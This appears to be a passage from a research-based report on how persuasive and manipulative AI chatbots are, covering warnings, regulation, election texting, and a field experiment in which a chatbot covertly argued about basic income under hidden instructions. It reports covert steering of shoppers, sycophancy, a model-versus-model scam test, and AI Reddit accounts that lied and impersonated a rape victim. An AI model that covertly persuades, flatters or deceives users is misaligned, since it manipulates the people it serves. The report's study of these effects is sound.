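The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protects people without making them distrust everything. But people could trust AI in general and still dismiss accurate information from the chatbot they are using. The researchers did not test this, and say future work should look at helpful persuasion.

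*Just the facts* partly tests how warnings affect persuasion with accurate information. When people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, its debunking reduced belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice. The notice therefore weakened the debunking by an estimated 1.8 points, though the true effect could plausibly range from a 6.1-point loss to a small gain. Warnings may weaken political persuasion more than factual corrections, but the studies used different warnings and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give the same warning to a random half of participants and have the chatbot argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others.

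Warnings about mistakes can also help when an AI gives advice rather than arguments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that participants in a medical task followed fewer of an AI's wrong recommendations when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right, although "wrong 20% of the time" and "right 80% of the time" mean the same thing.

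A single notice is unlikely to be enough for someone who talks to a chatbot for months, since people may stop paying attention to it. A warning about sycophancy may also fail to end a delusional spiral, because the user can't tell which replies are flattery.

### What developers can do

Developers can test a model for manipulation before they release it. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get money from another model that plays a potential victim. The success rate reached 57%. The LLMimic experiment used the same task with people, and its scammer persuaded only 32% of those who had watched the video. That group was small and knew the money was imaginary, but the difference is another reason not to substitute simulated victims for people.

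Companies disagree about how much priority to give such tests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its main safety framework tracks and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward in post-training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Such a test can show whether a new model flatters less, but not whether its users hold fewer false beliefs or depend on it less. The simulation of delusional spirals also suggested that some of the risk may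 remain if sycophancy is only partly reduced.

The experiments on conspiracy theories give better evidence for refusals and accuracy rules, since both limited how well chatbots could promote the theories. At least in one experiment, the accuracy rule was a good safeguard because it did this without weakening debunking or requiring users to be more suspicious.

### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricks someone into giving up essential medicine could meet all these conditions, but one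 that moves someone 10 points on housing policy with a selective list of true facts probably would not.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label of this kind the week before the duty began, and it did not reduce persuasion. The rule still serves people's interest in knowing what they are talking to, and labels might matter more in a social media feed, where machine accounts can pose as ordinary people.

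American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as companions. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, also requires such a procedure, and requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children to take a break.

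These laws address attachment and self-harm more than changes of opinion, so the label experiments provide little evidence of whether the laws work. Someone who already knows a companion is artificial may learn nothing from a reminder, but the interruption might still prompt them to stop chatting. Companies could test this by randomly varying how often adults receive reminders beyond the legal minimum, then comparing how long they chat and how much time they spend with other people.

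None of these rules clearly requires an ordinary chatbot to disclose that someone has told it to change a user's mind, although that disclosure has the best evidence behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people. They add that regulators would need to be able to check the disclosures, because an operator could state a false purpose.

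## Carrying laboratory results over to daily life

Most experiments so far paid people to talk to a chatbot, so their results apply once a conversation is under way. Outside the laboratory, a persuader must first reach people and get their attention. Those people must then stay in the conversation, change their view, keep the new view and act on it. A persuader who loses most people at any one of these steps will have little influence, however good the arguments are.

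### From a text message to a vote

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots that texted voters and answered their replies. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

To estimate how many votes this might produce, we also need to know how much a conversation changes people's views. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support was about 13 percentage points higher right after the chat and about 5 points higher five weeks later.

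The table follows a million texts through the chain. It assumes that every text arrives, that a candidate would gain as much as this policy did, and that 60% of the people persuaded vote.

| Step | Share who get through it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches them | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| They reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| They stay | 15% | 2,550 |
| They change their view | 13% | 332 |
| They keep the new view for five weeks | 38% (5 ÷ 13) | 128 |
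| They vote | 60% | 77 |

A million texts would therefore produce about 77 votes. If we had applied the 13-point laboratory effect to everyone on the phone list, we would have predicted 130,000 converts.

The estimate is rough. An hour is a long time to text a chatbot, and in the experiment Claude typically wrote only about 260 words over five turns, so some people who left sooner probably read enough to change their minds. If everyone who replied were affected as much as the experiment's participants, the total would be 510 votes. But many of those who reply may already support the candidate, which would lower the total.

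### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the field experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota an invitation to try a new AI service. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had most of the features of a commercial chatbot, such as web search and voice. People could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to get used to the service by doing tasks like planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. They registered their analysis plan before collecting any results.

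- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something like jobs, money or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

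Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, but only in about 3.4% of their conversations.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row counts support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and everything else as a no.

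| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Imaginary ballot (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so unequal drop-out can't explain the gap. The covert effect passed the preregistered test, which looked only for movement towards the chatbot's side. But its interval just touches zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

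Some people in the covert group noticed the persuasion. The group was 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than the ordinary chatbot's users to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that secretly persuaded its users would lose customers. The evidence for that is mixed, because the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages.

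### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a company can't force its users into openly persuasive conversations. Their results support this for a company that slips in an occasional remark. But the tenfold gap has several causes, some of which would not apply elsewhere.

Some people in the covert group never heard the argument, but this explains only a factor of two in the gap between the covert and open effects. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who heard the argument because of them, the effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

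One likely reason is that the covert remarks were short. When basic income came up covertly, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks before the survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the UK study of political issues, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten. A second survey planned for four weeks later could have checked this, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect in the first survey was so small.

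Secrecy doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle when people are already talking about the subject. In an earlier pilot, the researchers paid the same pool of people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The secret argument moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable by nine weeks.

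Velez and colleagues also report that people whose earlier chats offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest, even though they averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations compared with 0.78. This is weak evidence that more exposure wouldn't persuade people more. If every conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect.

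A more determined company might influence users more than this one did. It could train the model to persuade, favour slanted sources or tilt its answers on many subjects at once. It might also influence them less, since most political issues are more polarised than basic income. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of chatbot users will still greatly overstate the result. The laboratory figure is a better guide to what happens when a user asks about the subject and stays to discuss it.

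### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns can buy attention, so chatbots can also be compared with older methods by price. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with an advertisement. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of their study gives $48–75 for chatbots.

For the advertisement, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. A video of a human advocate had raised support by about 5 percentage points in the long run, about as much as the chatbot had. Since people in an experiment have to watch, they assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of that effect. It would then win one vote per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

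They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, cost $2.39. They assumed the full 5-point effect would carry over, so the lowest cost per vote was $2.39 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $48.

The comparison therefore discounts the advertisement's effect by 99% but doesn't discount the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their result depends on it. They had asked 12 experts how much of the laboratory effect a YouTube advertisement would keep, and they used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer was 14%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

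| Share of the laboratory effect that carries over | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (the original estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The same discount for both may be too large for the chatbot, because someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. The models were also older, and Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the chatbot's cost by about a third, which is small compared with the differences in the table. We can't tell from this estimate which method is cheaper.

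Chen, Kalla and colleagues also argue that advertisements are easier to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw their offer of a dollar to talk to a chatbot, 73 sent it at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. They expect a month of YouTube advertising to reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 votes. The two estimates are nearly the same per person reached, so they show little advantage for advertisements. But Chen and colleagues say 57,000 may be an upper limit, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

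### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI widely in 2026, though mostly out of public view. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of American political consultants used AI every day, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Tadepalli reports that campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans spent about 90% of it.

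Chatbots that texted voters were newer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to reach more voters than volunteers could. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that year, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, so about 1% of those texted responded. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the texts went to voters identified as undecided and that the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant.

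Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. A defeat for Parsi wouldn't show that a chatbot didn't help, since candidates who expect to lose have more reason to try something new. People also read too much into defeats. Stocktonia reports on a case study that attributed Tom Steyer's third place in California's primary for governor partly to unflattering chatbot answers. Voters had many other reasons to prefer someone else, and nobody knows how Steyer would have done if the answers had been more favorable.

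Tadepalli argues more carefully from the national results. If AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have swung late towards the Republicans, who paid for most of the AI advertisements, and the polls would have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This counts against a very large effect, but not a modest one. Polls can be wrong by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. AI-generated videos also differ from conversations, so the spending is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that works best in experiments. Polling error would hide the effect of even a successful chatbot campaign. In the worked example, a million texts produced between 77 and 510 votes, while a four-point polling error is 40,000 votes in every million.

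Campaigns could get much better evidence cheaply. They could leave a random tenth of voters off the chatbot's phone list, then survey both groups after the election and check public records to see who voted.

### Influence operations

Covert campaigns by foreign governments have had little visible success with AI. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five operations that had used its models. Tadepalli points out that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, so none had gained a real audience. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

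These are only the operations that OpenAI caught. One that attracted real followers by seeming genuine might be harder to detect, so the operations OpenAI caught could be less effective on average than those it missed. The models in that report are also several generations old. The evidence shows that access to a model that writes well doesn't bring an audience. It doesn't rule out the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear, which depends on many accounts building an audience together.

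### Steering people who ask for advice

Customers come to a shopping assistant for recommendations, so it already has an audience. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far such an assistant could steer customers' choices. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

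Afterwards they asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
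| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 points. This was not statistically significant, but with standard errors of about 2.5 points in each group, the true reduction could be 10 points or more. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, it was about a third less successful. People still picked sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance, and few could tell that they were being persuaded.

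Participants could also swap their book for $1, and more than 60% of each group did. Participants the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, but most of those who had first kept it still did. That may be because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. If a company promoted whatever earned it the most, its sponsored products could be worse than the alternatives.

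Choosing a free novel is a small decision, and few people start with a firm view of which one they want, so the result doesn't carry over to views on abortion or immigration. It does show that covert steering can be strong when the user raises the subject, has to choose something and relies on the chatbot to narrow the options. Someone who asks which savings account or local candidate to pick may be in much the same position.

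### Persuasion in ordinary answers

Chatbots may also influence people without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Another model played the user, and a separate model checked each reply against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 chatbot replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions.

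The number sounds alarming mainly because the list of techniques is so broad. The most common technique, found in 69% of replies, was "logical appeal", which would include an ordinary explanation of why the sky is blue. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. The audit didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and the users weren't real. The audit shows that chatbots routinely reason and cite evidence when answering questions, but not that they push people in a particular direction.

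To find out whether a chatbot leans one way, an auditor would have to ask it the same questions from both sides and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits of this kind because, when a company secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, the change still shows in what the chatbot writes. Auditors would need to ask many times, since the hidden argument appeared in only about one in 30 conversations in the Velez experiment.

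### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone who is listening is the easy part. AI has made arguments easier to produce, but people have no more time to listen, and changing a view someone already holds is harder still. Simon expects these limits to hold for the foreseeable future, for both helpful and harmful persuasion. The 1.7% reply rate and the advertisements on Meta support this for anyone who has to find an audience.

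The companies behind popular chatbots already have an audience, because people choose to bring them questions about politics. In Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), 15% of voters said they planned to ask a chatbot about candidates, and 62% said they would use Google search, which now puts AI-written answers at the top. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* gives an estimate of 650,000 questions about politics a week.

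How much this matters depends on how many of these users are undecided. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics are often the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is probably undecided and may soon act on the answer. Simon's argument is therefore stronger when applied to campaigns than to the companies that supply the answers.

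Tadepalli goes further and argues that the experiments are misleading because they test persuasion in "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default. Outside the lab, persuaders face people who would rather not listen. If AI were as persuasive as it appears in the experiments, Tadepalli argues, we should have seen the effects by now in elections or on social media.

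In the field experiment, Velez and colleagues drew the covert group and the open-conversation group from the same volunteers, so a difference in how firmly people held their beliefs can't explain why one group moved ten times as far as the other. The groups differed in the conversation they had. Both had chosen to join a study, though, so we still don't know how people who ignored the invitation would have responded.

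AI has also persuaded people outside the laboratory at least once. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a secret Reddit trial that researchers abandoned after a backlash. On a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, the AI accounts did better than about 98% of real users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Because people on the forum had asked for arguments, the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can get people's attention. But it suggests that AI can persuade people who haven't been paid to listen and who can read rival replies from humans.

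Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. That estimate is reasonable if ability includes finding an audience. For forecasting the risk, it is safer to assess persuasive skill and audience separately, because a skilled persuader with no audience could quickly become influential if it gained one.

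Personal agents might provide that audience. OpenAI has opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

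An agent that can message its users first doesn't have to wait for them to mention jobs or taxes, as the chatbot in the field experiment did. It can also take the last step in the chain itself, by buying the product or making the donation. But users may ignore its unwanted messages, as they ignore campaign texts, or switch the agent off. A developer could test this by having the agent raise a harmless subject with a random half of its users, then comparing the two halves a month later on what they believe about the subject and how many have turned off the agent's messages.
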